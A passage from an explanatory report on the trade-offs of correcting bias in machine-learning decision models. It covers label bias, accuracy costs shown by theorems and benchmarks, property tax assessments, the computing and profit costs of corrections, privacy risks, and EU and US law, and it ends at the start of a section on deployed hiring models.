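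*How to be fair?* (2024) makes the general argument mathematically. If the unbiased data would satisfy the chosen fairness measure, a model that predicts those data accurately will satisfy it too, so the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears. The paper also shows how to check whether biased labels could have turned fair data into the recorded data. This explanation is improbable for some datasets, and for others the check can show only that it is possible.

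Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and the German credit data because of known problems with both. The labels in their main datasets come from people's answers to a census survey rather than from decisions by managers or police officers. This makes the comparison more trustworthy, but the strongest evidence for group thresholds therefore comes from data without the kind of label bias found in hiring or arrest records.

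*The Fragility of Fairness* tested models trained to satisfy various fairness measures on 14 common benchmark datasets, calculating how large the true gaps between groups could be if the data were slightly biased. Even small amounts of bias could make the original result meaningless. Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it doesn't depend on the outcome labels. Equalized odds was less robust than a requirement on either error rate alone, because it fails if either rate differs between groups.

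Simulations avoid the problem because the researchers know the correct answers. Akpinar and colleagues added known faults to artificial data and compared an in-processing method with post-processing, both aiming for equalized odds. They measured how often each agreed with the best rule for the undamaged data. When the groups had equal base rates, the two methods handled missing records and wrong labels about equally well. In-processing did better when the base rates differed or when one group's features were faulty. In the second case, post-processing agreed less with the best rule for one of the groups as the fault grew.

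This reverses the ranking from the census data, but the two methods had different targets. Post-processing had to equalise the error rates exactly on the damaged training data, while in-processing could accept a small gap to gain accuracy. Akpinar and colleagues did not test post-processing thresholds that allowed a similar gap, so some of in-processing's advantage may have come from its looser requirement.

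## Do the corrections make predictions less accurate, and for whom?

A fairness requirement that changes a model's decisions usually lowers its accuracy on the data the developer has. If the labels in that data are wrong, measured accuracy may fall even though the predictions are no less correct. Developers can often improve both accuracy and fairness by adding better information. A real loss of accuracy may affect the better-off group, the group the correction was meant to help, or both.

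### Why a requirement lowers accuracy on the same data

Training searches for the most accurate rule that a given type of model can express. A fairness requirement excludes some rules, so the best remaining rule can't be more accurate on the training data than the original. It is equally accurate only if one of the most accurate rules already meets the requirement.

Demographic parity can make even a perfect model less accurate. If the invented company's hiring record was right, such a model selects 300 of the 600 applicants from group A and 100 of the 400 from group B. The way to equalise the selection rates with the fewest errors is to accept 100 unsuitable people from B, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%. Equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy, because a perfect model already selects every suitable person in both groups.

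With an imperfect model, the first steps towards equality reduce accuracy less than the later ones. Suppose the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being suitable and wants to accept more people from B. It starts with 40 people just below the cut-off, who each have a 45% chance. On average, 18 of them are suitable and 22 are not, so accepting them causes only four more errors than rejecting them. If the next 40 each have a 25% chance, accepting them causes 20 more errors than rejecting them. This is one reason why allowing a small gap, as Cruz and Hardt did, can avoid much of the loss in accuracy.

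### The best available compromises

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that the best compromises between the two (the Pareto frontier) all set a separate threshold for each group, applied to people's true chances of the positive outcome. This holds whichever method produces them. Wilms and Heitz assign a value to each right and wrong decision, both for the organisation that makes it and for the person it affects, and they score fairness by comparing the average benefit to people in each group.

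The proof works by swapping decisions. Suppose a lender approves someone in B with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects another with a 70% chance. Reversing both decisions leaves B's selection rate unchanged and makes the lender better off. The lender can keep making such swaps until everyone it approves in B has a higher chance of repaying than everyone it rejects, which amounts to using a threshold. The same argument applies to A, so any rule that isn't a pair of thresholds can be improved without changing the gap in selection rates.

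Wilms and Heitz credit earlier versions of this result to Corbett-Davies and colleagues and to Hardt and colleagues. Those versions covered complete equality in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and the new theorem also covers partial equality. The theorem implies that no pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing method using the same features can beat the best group thresholds. But it assumes that the true chances are known, and it allows only one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds.

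Some methods apply different thresholds to different groups without being explicitly designed to. Wilms and Heitz used the Adult census data to examine an in-processing method that had no access to the protected attribute. When the gap in selection rates was reduced to five points, the method was in effect applying a different threshold to each group, although the thresholds were blurred. It was also less accurate than using explicit thresholds.

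The theorem has a disturbing exception to the usual kind of threshold, because when a decision helps some people and harms others, the best compromise may favour the people with the lowest chances. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients from group A. Sixty have a 90% chance of having a disease, and 40 have a 40% chance. Treating a sick patient is worth 1 to the patient and 1 to the hospital. Treating a healthy patient is worth −1 to the patient, because of side effects, and −0.5 to the hospital. These values come from one of the paper's examples, but the patient numbers are invented.

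| Whom the hospital treats in A | Total benefit to patients | Total value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 55 |
| 20 of the likely patients | 16 | 17 |
| 30 of the likely patients and all 40 unlikely ones | 16 | 29.5 |

If group B can gain no more than 16 per 100 patients, equality requires group A's benefit to fall from 40 to 16. The hospital does better by treating all the patients unlikely to need treatment, whose side effects cancel part of the benefit to the others, than by simply treating fewer people. The hospital would refuse treatment to half of the patients most likely to need it. In the paper's simulation, such rules gave the best compromises whenever the permitted gap in average benefit was below 0.18. They can't arise when the fairness score compares selection rates.

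### Accuracy measured against the wrong labels

The argument that a requirement can only lower accuracy holds only if the labels are right. Suppose group B has 400 people, 200 of them qualified, and the data wrongly record 50 of the qualified people as unqualified. A perfect model would have a measured accuracy of only 87.5%, while a model that copied the recorded labels would score 100%.

A correction can still lower true accuracy if it accepts the wrong people. Of the 250 people recorded as unqualified, only 50 are qualified. If a developer started with the model that reproduces the recorded labels and accepted 100 of the 250 at random, about 20 would be qualified and 80 would not. Measured accuracy would fall by 25 percentage points and true accuracy by 15. The measured loss would be larger because the records would count the 20 qualified people as errors.

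### When a requirement recovers the right answer

Blum and Stangl proved that training with an equal opportunity requirement can select the right people even if nobody knows which labels are wrong. In the earlier example based on their model, the best rule would accept 300 of B's 600 applicants, but mislabelling leaves those 300 with 140 positive labels and 160 negative ones, so ordinary training rejects all of them. Suppose the file also contains 600 correctly labelled applicants from A. The best rule accepts 300 of them, 200 with positive labels and 100 with negative ones.

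Under equal opportunity, the learner can't reject everyone in B unless it also rejects everyone in A. Measured against the file, rejecting both sets of 300 would avoid 20 errors in B but add 100 in A. The learner therefore accepts both sets, which is the right decision.

In general, if B's share of the population is r, the best rule errs on a share h of cases in each group, and managers mislabel a share v of B's suitable people, the requirement recovers the best rule when

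(1 − r)(1 − 2h) + r[(1 − h)(1 − 2v) − h] > 0

The first term is what the learner gains by accepting the right people in A, and the second is what it appears to gain or lose by accepting them in B. With h = 1/3 and groups of equal size, the requirement works until managers mislabel half of B's suitable people. Without it, the limit is a quarter. If A is three times as large as B, the requirement works at any level of mislabelling below 100%. But when the left-hand side is negative, the learner rejects everyone in both groups. Similar conditions apply when some of B's records are missing.

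The theorem depends on which fairness measure is used. As in the example with four score bands, random mislabelling leaves B's recorded true positive rate unchanged but raises its recorded false positive rate. The best rule therefore still satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded data, with a true positive rate of 67% in both groups, but it violates equalized odds.

Blum and Stangl also considered demographic parity inadequate, but their counterexample involved missing records. Sharma and Deshpande later derived the exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. If mislabelling is the only fault in the data, these conditions reduce to the same inequality that applies to equal opportunity.

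The other assumptions are demanding. The groups must have equal base rates, and the best rule must have the same error rate in both, with its errors spread at random. Group A's labels must be correct, the model must be able to tell the groups apart, and the data must be unlimited.

The assumption of equal base rates matters most. Suppose the best rule would accept only 150 of B's 600 applicants, 100 of them suitable, and reject 150 other suitable applicants. Its true positive rate would then be 40% in B, compared with 67% in A. Enforcing equal opportunity would move the model away from the best rule and make it less accurate on the true labels. A developer can't tell from the biased file whether the base rates are equal. Blum and Stangl cite arrests for offences that different groups commit at similar rates as a case where the assumption may be reasonable.

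Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the other assumptions. The best rule can be more likely to misjudge some people than others, as long as no one's chance of being misjudged exceeds a fixed limit and the base rates stay equal. For more general data, they guarantee the right decision only for people whose outcomes are fairly predictable. With a limit of 30%, for example, the guarantee covers people whose true chance of the outcome is at most 30% or at least 70%. The guarantee also requires that the most accurate rule for these people already satisfy equal opportunity. Recovery may fail if the same bias damages the data repeatedly, which could happen when a model's decisions shape the records used to train the next one.

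### Uninformative features

A trade-off between fairness and accuracy can also arise when every label is correct, because the features are less informative for one group. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes this in terms of how well the features separate positive cases from negative ones.

Suppose half the people in each of two groups, A and B, are suitable for a job. On a test, unsuitable people average 1 point in both groups, while suitable people average 4 in A and 3 in B. Scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate thresholds are halfway between each group's two averages, at 2.5 for A and 2 for B.

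| Thresholds | A: suitable people missed / unsuitable people accepted | B: suitable people missed / unsuitable people accepted | Overall error in A | Overall error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate for each group | 6.7% / 6.7% | 15.9% / 15.9% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| B's threshold lowered to 1.5 | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% / 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| A's threshold raised to 3 | 15.9% / 2.3% | 15.9% / 15.9% | 9.1% | 15.9% |

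Both changes satisfy equal opportunity, and each lowers accuracy for one group. Dutta and colleagues prove this more generally using Chernoff information, which measures how well a group's positive and negative cases can be told apart. For bell curves like these, it is the squared distance between the averages, divided by 8, which gives 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B. If Chernoff information differs between groups, changing the most accurate rules to satisfy equal opportunity makes predictions worse, by this measure, for at least one group.

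They also prove that for any fair model that is less than optimal on the recorded data, there is an "ideal" dataset on which the same model would be both fair and as accurate as possible. They conclude that developers should measure accuracy against unbiased data. But the theorem guarantees an ideal dataset for every such model, so it is no evidence that the dataset describes the real population. To show that, a developer would need independent evidence, such as better measurements of the people concerned.

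Better measurements can also remove the trade-off. If a second test raised the distance between B's averages from 2 to 3, B's error rates would fall to 6.7%, the same as A's, and equal opportunity would no longer reduce accuracy.

### Property taxes

The largest body of field evidence on this question comes from American property taxes. Local assessors estimate each home's value, and the owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. It measured accuracy by comparing each home's assessment with its sale price.

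A property tax is fair here if owners of cheap and expensive homes pay the same share of their home's value. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. With a 1% tax, the first owner pays 1.2% of the home's real value and the second pays 0.9%. Assessments are called regressive when they tax cheaper homes more heavily, as in this example, and by one measure assessments in 98% of counties were regressive.

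Assessors' estimates are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, mainly because assessors lack information. Buyers can inspect the inside of a home, but most assessors rely on a few basic facts, so their estimates cluster around the local average. Adding informative features spreads the estimates out, which tends to improve both accuracy and fairness.

Smith and colleagues tested this by building two models for each of 2,059 counties. Both used the date of sale and three facts about each property, such as its size and year of construction, and one also used between 1 and 12 more facts. With the extra facts, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

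A model that uses only three facts is easy to improve, so the researchers also tried to improve the assessments that counties actually use. They added public census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race. Of 1,619 counties in states that don't cap increases in assessments, 238 had significant changes in both measures. Both improved in 229 of these counties, while in the other nine one improved and the other got worse. In neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, the new assessments were lower on average and more accurate.

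The widely quoted figure of over 99% comes from the first test and leaves out the 1,151 counties where at least one measure did not change significantly. In the second test, about 14% of all counties clearly improved on both measures. The sale prices may also be biased. Smith and colleagues cite research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods undervalued by as much as 23% compared with similar homes elsewhere.

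Making property tax assessments more accurate on average can also make them less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, where owners can appeal an assessment they think is too high, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, so average accuracy may rise, but they mostly lower taxes on expensive homes, which can make the system more regressive.

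This evidence is consistent with the argument that a fairness requirement reduces accuracy. Such a requirement restricts the choice among rules that the existing features allow, whereas new features make better rules possible. Smith and colleagues did not require their models to be fair, and they accept that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy may be more common where assessments are already close to the best achievable. Their definition of fairness also makes the two goals more likely to agree, because an assessor who valued every home correctly would be perfectly fair. Under other definitions, such as demographic parity, perfectly accurate predictions can still be unfair.

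### How limited data can shift the burden

The theorems about the Pareto frontier assume that the developer knows the true patterns in the population. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a developer who must estimate those patterns from a limited sample and use a single model for both groups. They find that estimation error can raise one group's prediction error and lower the other's, even when it barely changes the overall result.

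The earlier example about career breaks shows how. Among recruits who had a break, 30% did well in A and 70% in B. Suppose breaks are equally common in both groups and the developer gives the groups equal weight. The best single prediction for someone with a break is then 50%, which is 20 points off for each group. If breaks are instead half as common in the sample from B as in the sample from A, the model would predict 43%, which is 13 points off for A and 27 for B. The extra squared error from using a single prediction falls by 56% for A and rises by 78% for B, an average rise of about 11%, although the developer meant to treat the groups equally.

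Fallah and colleagues also work out how to split data collection between the groups, mainly for linear models, which add up weighted features. If the developer knows how the features are distributed in each group, it should collect more outcomes from the group that has more weight in its objective, more variable features or less predictable outcomes. If it doesn't know the distributions and the features mean very different things in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from each. Such a lender might need repayment records from as many minority borrowers as majority ones, even if minority borrowers are a tenth of its customers.

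### Who gains and who loses on tabular data

Overall accuracy can hide large changes in who gets a favourable decision. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight corrections to five standard datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit. Each task combined a dataset, one or more protected attributes and one of four types of model. The 32 tasks with a single protected attribute gave 256 combinations of correction and task.

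| Measure and group | Rose significantly | No significant change | Fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, advantaged group | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Selection rate, disadvantaged group | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 55% | 40% | 4% |

The corrections therefore usually helped the disadvantaged group but often harmed the other group. The researchers call this pattern zero-sum, but the gains and losses were not equal. The next table gives the average true positive rates for four of the methods. FairSMOTE rebalances the training data and removes labels that it identifies as biased.

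| Method | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| FairSMOTE | 66.9% | 68.7% |

Equalized odds post-processing took more from the advantaged group than it gave to the disadvantaged group, while FairSMOTE gave the disadvantaged group more than it took from the advantaged one. Both groups' false positive rates usually moved in the same direction as their true positive rates. The study counts a false positive as a benefit to the recipient, which is doubtful when the recipient can't repay a loan.

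When the researchers divided people by two attributes at once, such as race and sex, the selection rate rose for the least advantaged of the four groups in 68% of cases and fell for the most advantaged in 49%. For the second most advantaged group, it rose almost as often as it fell.

The researchers then tried to avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair, the method they considered the most advanced, only to the disadvantaged group. Everyone else kept the original model's decision. Compared with standard MirrorFair, the disadvantaged group's selection rate was practically unchanged, and the advantaged group's was significantly higher in 19 of the 32 tasks. Accuracy was similar in 28 tasks, but the gap in selection rates between the groups was significantly larger in 16 and smaller in only one.

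This approach also depends on being able to make more favourable decisions. It raised the overall selection rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points compared with no correction, while the standard version raised it by 2.3. The difference is 10 more loans or jobs per 1,000 applicants. A court could release more defendants whom the model rates as low-risk, but an employer with 50 vacancies can't hire more people from B without hiring fewer from A.

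### Levelling down on images

Corrections have worked less well on image models. Chen, Li and colleagues report that earlier studies of image and language models found levelling down, where one group loses and the other gains nothing. One explanation is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so they can meet the fairness requirement on the training images without becoming fairer or more accurate on new ones. The tabular models that Chen, Li and colleagues studied still had an average error of 9% on the training data after correction, and the effects on each group carried over to the test data. This is consistent with the explanation but does not test it directly.

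In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared corrections with ordinary training on seven image datasets, mostly of faces and skin lesions. They tuned the ordinary training carefully, because a poorly tuned baseline makes any correction look good. For each correction and dataset, they looked for a version that helped both groups. If there was none, they accepted one that narrowed the gap but harmed the advantaged group. They accepted a version that harmed both groups only if neither of the others existed.

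The most successful method, RandAugment, was not designed for fairness. It applies random distortions to the training images, such as rotations and changes of colour, so that the model sees more varied examples. The other 12 methods gave 83 results on the test images:

| Result compared with ordinary training | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Better for both groups | 22 |
| Better for the disadvantaged group, worse for the other | 9 |
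| Worse for both groups | 39 |
| Worse for the disadvantaged group, better for the other | 13 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but predictions got worse for both groups in almost half of the results, even though the researchers had looked for versions that would avoid this. GapReg, which penalizes differences between groups during training, made predictions worse for both groups on five of the seven datasets and didn't improve them for both groups on any.

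On pictures of skin lesions, GapReg narrowed the gap between younger and older patients in how well the model recognised cancer, from 4.1 to 3.1 points of AUC (here multiplied by 100). But overall AUC fell from 88.4 to 85.0, and AUC for the worse-off age group fell from 84.7 to 82.6. Measuring only the gap would therefore show an improvement, even though the model became worse at recognising cancer in the group where it already performed worst.

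Under some definitions of fairness, making predictions worse for the better-off group can't improve a system's score. One example is the max-min score in Wilms and Heitz's framework, which is based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging a system by how well its worst-off members do.

Whether RandAugment appears to help also depends on the measure. Overall performance rose on all seven datasets, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The worse-off group's performance rose on six and was practically unchanged on the seventh. The gap between the groups narrowed on only two datasets, and on the other five the better-off group gained more. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as consistently improving equality between groups. A developer who judged RandAugment only by the gap would have rejected it on those five datasets, although it left neither group noticeably worse off.

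## What do the corrections cost in money, computing, personal data and legal risk?

Computing is usually the smallest expense in correcting a model for tabular data. Better labels, lost business and legal disputes can cost far more, and some corrections need personal information that the organisation doesn't have or isn't allowed to collect.

### Computing time and energy

Setting group thresholds requires no retraining, because a program only has to try different cut-offs on scores the model has already produced. Reweighing trains the model once on the weighted records, which takes about as long as ordinary training. Exponentiated gradient trains the model repeatedly, and took about ten times as long as ordinary training in Cruz and Hardt's tests. Each round gives more weight to the cases where the last model broke the fairness requirement, and the program then combines the resulting models.

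De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms*, measured the energy and time that six corrections used, none of them post-processing. They combined each with four types of model on four datasets and repeated every run 30 times. These are the averages for the Adult census data:

| Method | Energy (joules) | Training time (seconds) | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates (points) |
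|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 280 | 2.0 | 86% | 22 |
| Reweighing | 270 | 2.0 | 85% | 16 |
| Prejudice remover | 150 | 0.5 | 80% | 10 |
| Gerry fair classifier | 88 | 0.4 | 84% | 18 |
| Meta fair classifier | 93 | 0.5 | 39% | 1 |
| Grid search | 1,000 | 7.9 | 80% | 17 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 5,300 | 43 | 80% | 1 |

Across the four datasets, exponentiated gradient took about 20 to 200 times as long as ordinary training. It still used little energy. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 5,300 joules of electricity costs about a fiftieth of a cent. The extra time matters more for large models, because a 20-fold increase would turn one day of training into 20 days. On the Adult dataset, exponentiated gradient also needed about 14 times as much storage as the uncorrected model.

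Three of the in-processing methods used less energy than no correction, probably because they fit simpler models. But the meta fair classifier's low energy use doesn't make it worth using, because its accuracy of 39% is far below the 75% or so that a developer could get by predicting a low income for everyone.

### Routine practices as a cheap correction

Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, tested whether developers could make models fairer through routine steps such as filling in missing values, duplicating rare cases or dropping weak features. They applied eight such practices to random forests on five datasets. Their paper promises a "cost-effective" evaluation, but the cost it measures is lost predictive performance, not money or time:

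cost-effectiveness ratio = performance lost / fairness gained

Parziale and colleagues divide the accuracy a practice loses by the fairness it gains, so losing one point of accuracy to gain four points of fairness gives a ratio of 0.25. They recommend a practice if its ratio is between −1 and 1. Most ways of preparing the data met this standard. Duplicating rare cases, for example, scored between −0.08 and 0.31 on the four datasets where they could calculate a ratio. But mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to expose faults, scored 30 on the Portuguese bank's marketing data. Taken together, the eight practices significantly changed all three fairness measures on the German credit data but none on the Adult dataset.

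The ratio is seriously flawed because it doesn't distinguish improvements from losses. It is −0.25 if accuracy improves by one point and fairness by four, but also if they get worse by those amounts, and the rule recommends the practice in both cases. On the German credit data, two methods of filling in missing values had exactly the same ratio as a change in how the file codes its categories. That file has no missing values, so the ratio can't reflect any benefit from filling them in. These practices are cheap to try, but a developer should look at accuracy and fairness separately.

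### Lost profit

Correcting a model may cost a lender much more in lost profit from changed decisions than in computing. Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender kept 93% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80% under equalized odds. Kozodoi and colleagues' *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) tested eight corrections on seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. The table shows the average changes relative to an uncorrected model.

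| Correction | Change in profit | Change in the gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −23% | −61% |
| Aligning features by rank | −11% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | −4% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −14% | −3% |
| Meta fair classifier | −7% | +21% |
| Reject-option classification | −31% | −75% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | −60% | +11% |
| Recalibrating each group's scores | −27% | +108% |

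A lender can do better than these averages by choosing among models. When Kozodoi and colleagues picked the best compromises from all the models they had trained, keeping the gap in error rates below 0.2 cost 4.9% of profit on average, and removing the gap entirely cost more than 35%. However, 0.2 is not a very strict limit, since the average uncorrected model on a Taiwanese dataset already had a gap of only 0.09.

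The figures for individual methods need even more caution. Equalized odds post-processing is meant to close the gap in error rates, but here the gap widened. The AUC also fell by 16%, which suggests the procedure discarded much of the detail in the scores. These results conflict with Cruz and Hardt's for carefully set thresholds, so they are weak evidence about how much adjusting thresholds must reduce predictive performance.

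The comparison also mixes different underlying models, which Cruz and Hardt's "unprocessing" was designed to avoid. The uncorrected figure is an average over four types of model, while each in-processing method uses its own model. On the Taiwanese data, five of the eight corrections made more profit than the uncorrected average. The prejudice remover earned 8.8 cents per euro lent, compared with the uncorrected average of 6.4 cents. That increase probably came from a better underlying model for those data rather than from fairness.

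The definition of profit also exaggerates the percentages. It counts the interest lost by rejecting good borrowers twice, first by leaving it out of earnings and then by subtracting it. Suppose 100 creditworthy people each apply for a €1,000 loan that would earn €266, the return assumed in the study. A bank that approves 80 of them earns €21,280. If a correction reduces this to 70, earnings fall by 12.5%, to €18,620. Under the study's formula, profit falls by a third, from €15,960 to €10,640.

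### Labels, records and audits

The cost of better labels depends mainly on who has to judge them. Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes to review a patient's file, or $50 per file. If about 20% of a group's labels are wrong, reviewing 250 randomly chosen files would usually estimate that share to within five percentage points. Doing this for two groups would cost $25,000, while relabelling 50,000 patients, roughly the number in Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital study, would cost $2.5 million. Checking a sample first therefore makes sense before deciding whether to pay for the rest.

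Sometimes the organisation already has the data for a better label, as the manufacturer of the hospital tool did. Learning about people with no recorded outcome is harder. A lender might make $1,000 loans to 500 people it would normally reject. If 40% of them defaulted, and the lender lost $500 on each default and earned $100 on each of the other loans, the experiment would cost $70,000. It would provide repayment records that reweighting the old data could not.

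Some organisations must also pay for audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, which can build up daily. The required audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It would show that a tool rejects most of one group, but not whether the training labels behind those rejections were wrong.

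### Finding out who belongs to which group

Most of these corrections require the protected attribute for everyone in the training data, and group thresholds usually require it for each new applicant as well. Many organisations don't have this data. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask consumer loan applicants about their race or sex, although they must collect this information for most mortgages. A common substitute is to infer the group from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did in their mortgage study.

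Mistakes in the inferred groups can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Random mistakes mix the groups together and hide part of the gap, as in the earlier example where 20% of group records were wrong. Mistakes related to the decisions can exaggerate it. The hiring model that accepts everyone in the south of town and nobody in the north selects 90% of A and 10% of B, a gap of 80 percentage points. An auditor who assumed that everyone in the south belonged to A and everyone in the north to B would measure a gap of 100 points.

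If the company used those guesses to lower the threshold for B, the 60 applicants from A who live in the north would also benefit, while the 40 from B who live in the south would not.

Collecting the real attribute avoids these mistakes but gives the organisation more sensitive data to protect. Fairness corrections can also make several kinds of attack easier, according to earlier research cited in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026). One is membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in those data had been treated for depression, a successful attack would reveal that the person had been too. A likely reason for the extra risk is that a correction can make a model fit the few records from a small group more closely.

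Bosri and colleagues also surveyed 777 people in the United States about such compromises. Some participants weighed fairness against accuracy, privacy and protection from tampering, while the others weighed protection from tampering against accuracy and privacy. The answers depended heavily on whether the decision concerned insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages, so a company can't assume customers will accept the same compromise for every kind of decision.

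### European rules on examining and correcting data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software for hiring, credit scoring and several other sensitive purposes as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

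*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, by Ceccon and colleagues, points out that the rules create legal uncertainty by leaving the practical details undefined. Article 10 doesn't specify how large a gap a developer may leave or whether a simple method such as reweighing is enough. A company may therefore have to pay for legal advice and documentation even if the correction itself takes seconds.

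EU law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not to data about sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other organisations, and record why they needed it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

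These conditions suit a one-off correction of training data better than group thresholds. A bank that used a different threshold for each ethnic group would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the system, and the exception does not clearly allow that.

The original Act would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The Commission also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Existing European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

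### American law on treating groups differently

Group thresholds are legally risky in the United States because they look like disparate treatment, even if their purpose is to correct a bias. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear which hiring models count as tests, but an employer that used group thresholds, the method best supported by the benchmarks, would risk a lawsuit.

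Lawyers usually consider it safer to correct the data before training, partly because of the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

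By analogy, a company could improve its data before it trains a model, then apply the same model and threshold to everyone. The safest changes, such as replacing medical spending with a better measure of health, don't depend on anyone's race. Reweighing and relabelling are less clearly safe, because they treat past records differently according to group. Aligning features by rank is also a pre-processing method, but it is riskier still because the company must know a new applicant's group to adjust their features. The legal risk therefore depends mainly on whether a person's group affects their own decision, and only indirectly on whether the correction comes before or after training.

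Federal policy has increased this imbalance. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved to drop disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination, and the EEOC plans to rescind its guidelines on the subject, including the four-fifths rule. A company now has less reason to fear federal action over unequal outcomes, but may still face a claim if it uses race to correct them.

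Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. An employer can lose under Title VII even after showing that a practice is necessary for the business, if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm. If a better label or feature would narrow a gap without making the predictions worse, its low cost makes doing nothing harder to justify.

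### The cost of leaving a biased system alone

The cost of a correction appears in a company's accounts, but much of the harm from bias does not, because it falls on people the company turned away. In the earlier example with four score bands, lowering B's threshold by one band approved 30 more people who would repay and 36 who would not. If each loan is for €1,000, then under Kozodoi and colleagues' assumptions a repaid loan earns the lender €266 and a default costs it €275 on average. The change would cost the lender about €1,900, or €64 for each additional creditworthy borrower. A fair comparison also has to include the effects on borrowers. Many of the 30 who repay would probably gain more than €64 from the loan, but the 36 who default could end up with debts and damaged credit records.

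Correcting a fault can also benefit the organisation. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the gap between them in misallocated credit. Misallocation includes rejecting people whose loans would have made economic sense, so lenders were losing good business because of poor information. The hospital tool was meant to find the sickest patients, and choosing a better label made it more accurate at finding them.

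The legal costs of inaction are harder to predict, but they can far exceed the price of testing a model. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts's attorney general, including a claim that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, developers that fail to meet their duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

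A closely watched American case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company asked the court to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group, arguing that it is only a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. The court has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027.

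## Do corrected systems stay fair in use?

A correction that closes a gap between groups on test data may fail on the people who later apply. Evidence from working systems is scarce because companies and governments rarely release the decisions their models make. Two cases are well documented. In one, a vendor tried to remove adverse impact from every hiring model it built, and in the other, a city reweighed its training data to protect migrants. In both cases, earlier tests had missed gaps that appeared once the systems were in use.

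### A vendor's hiring models

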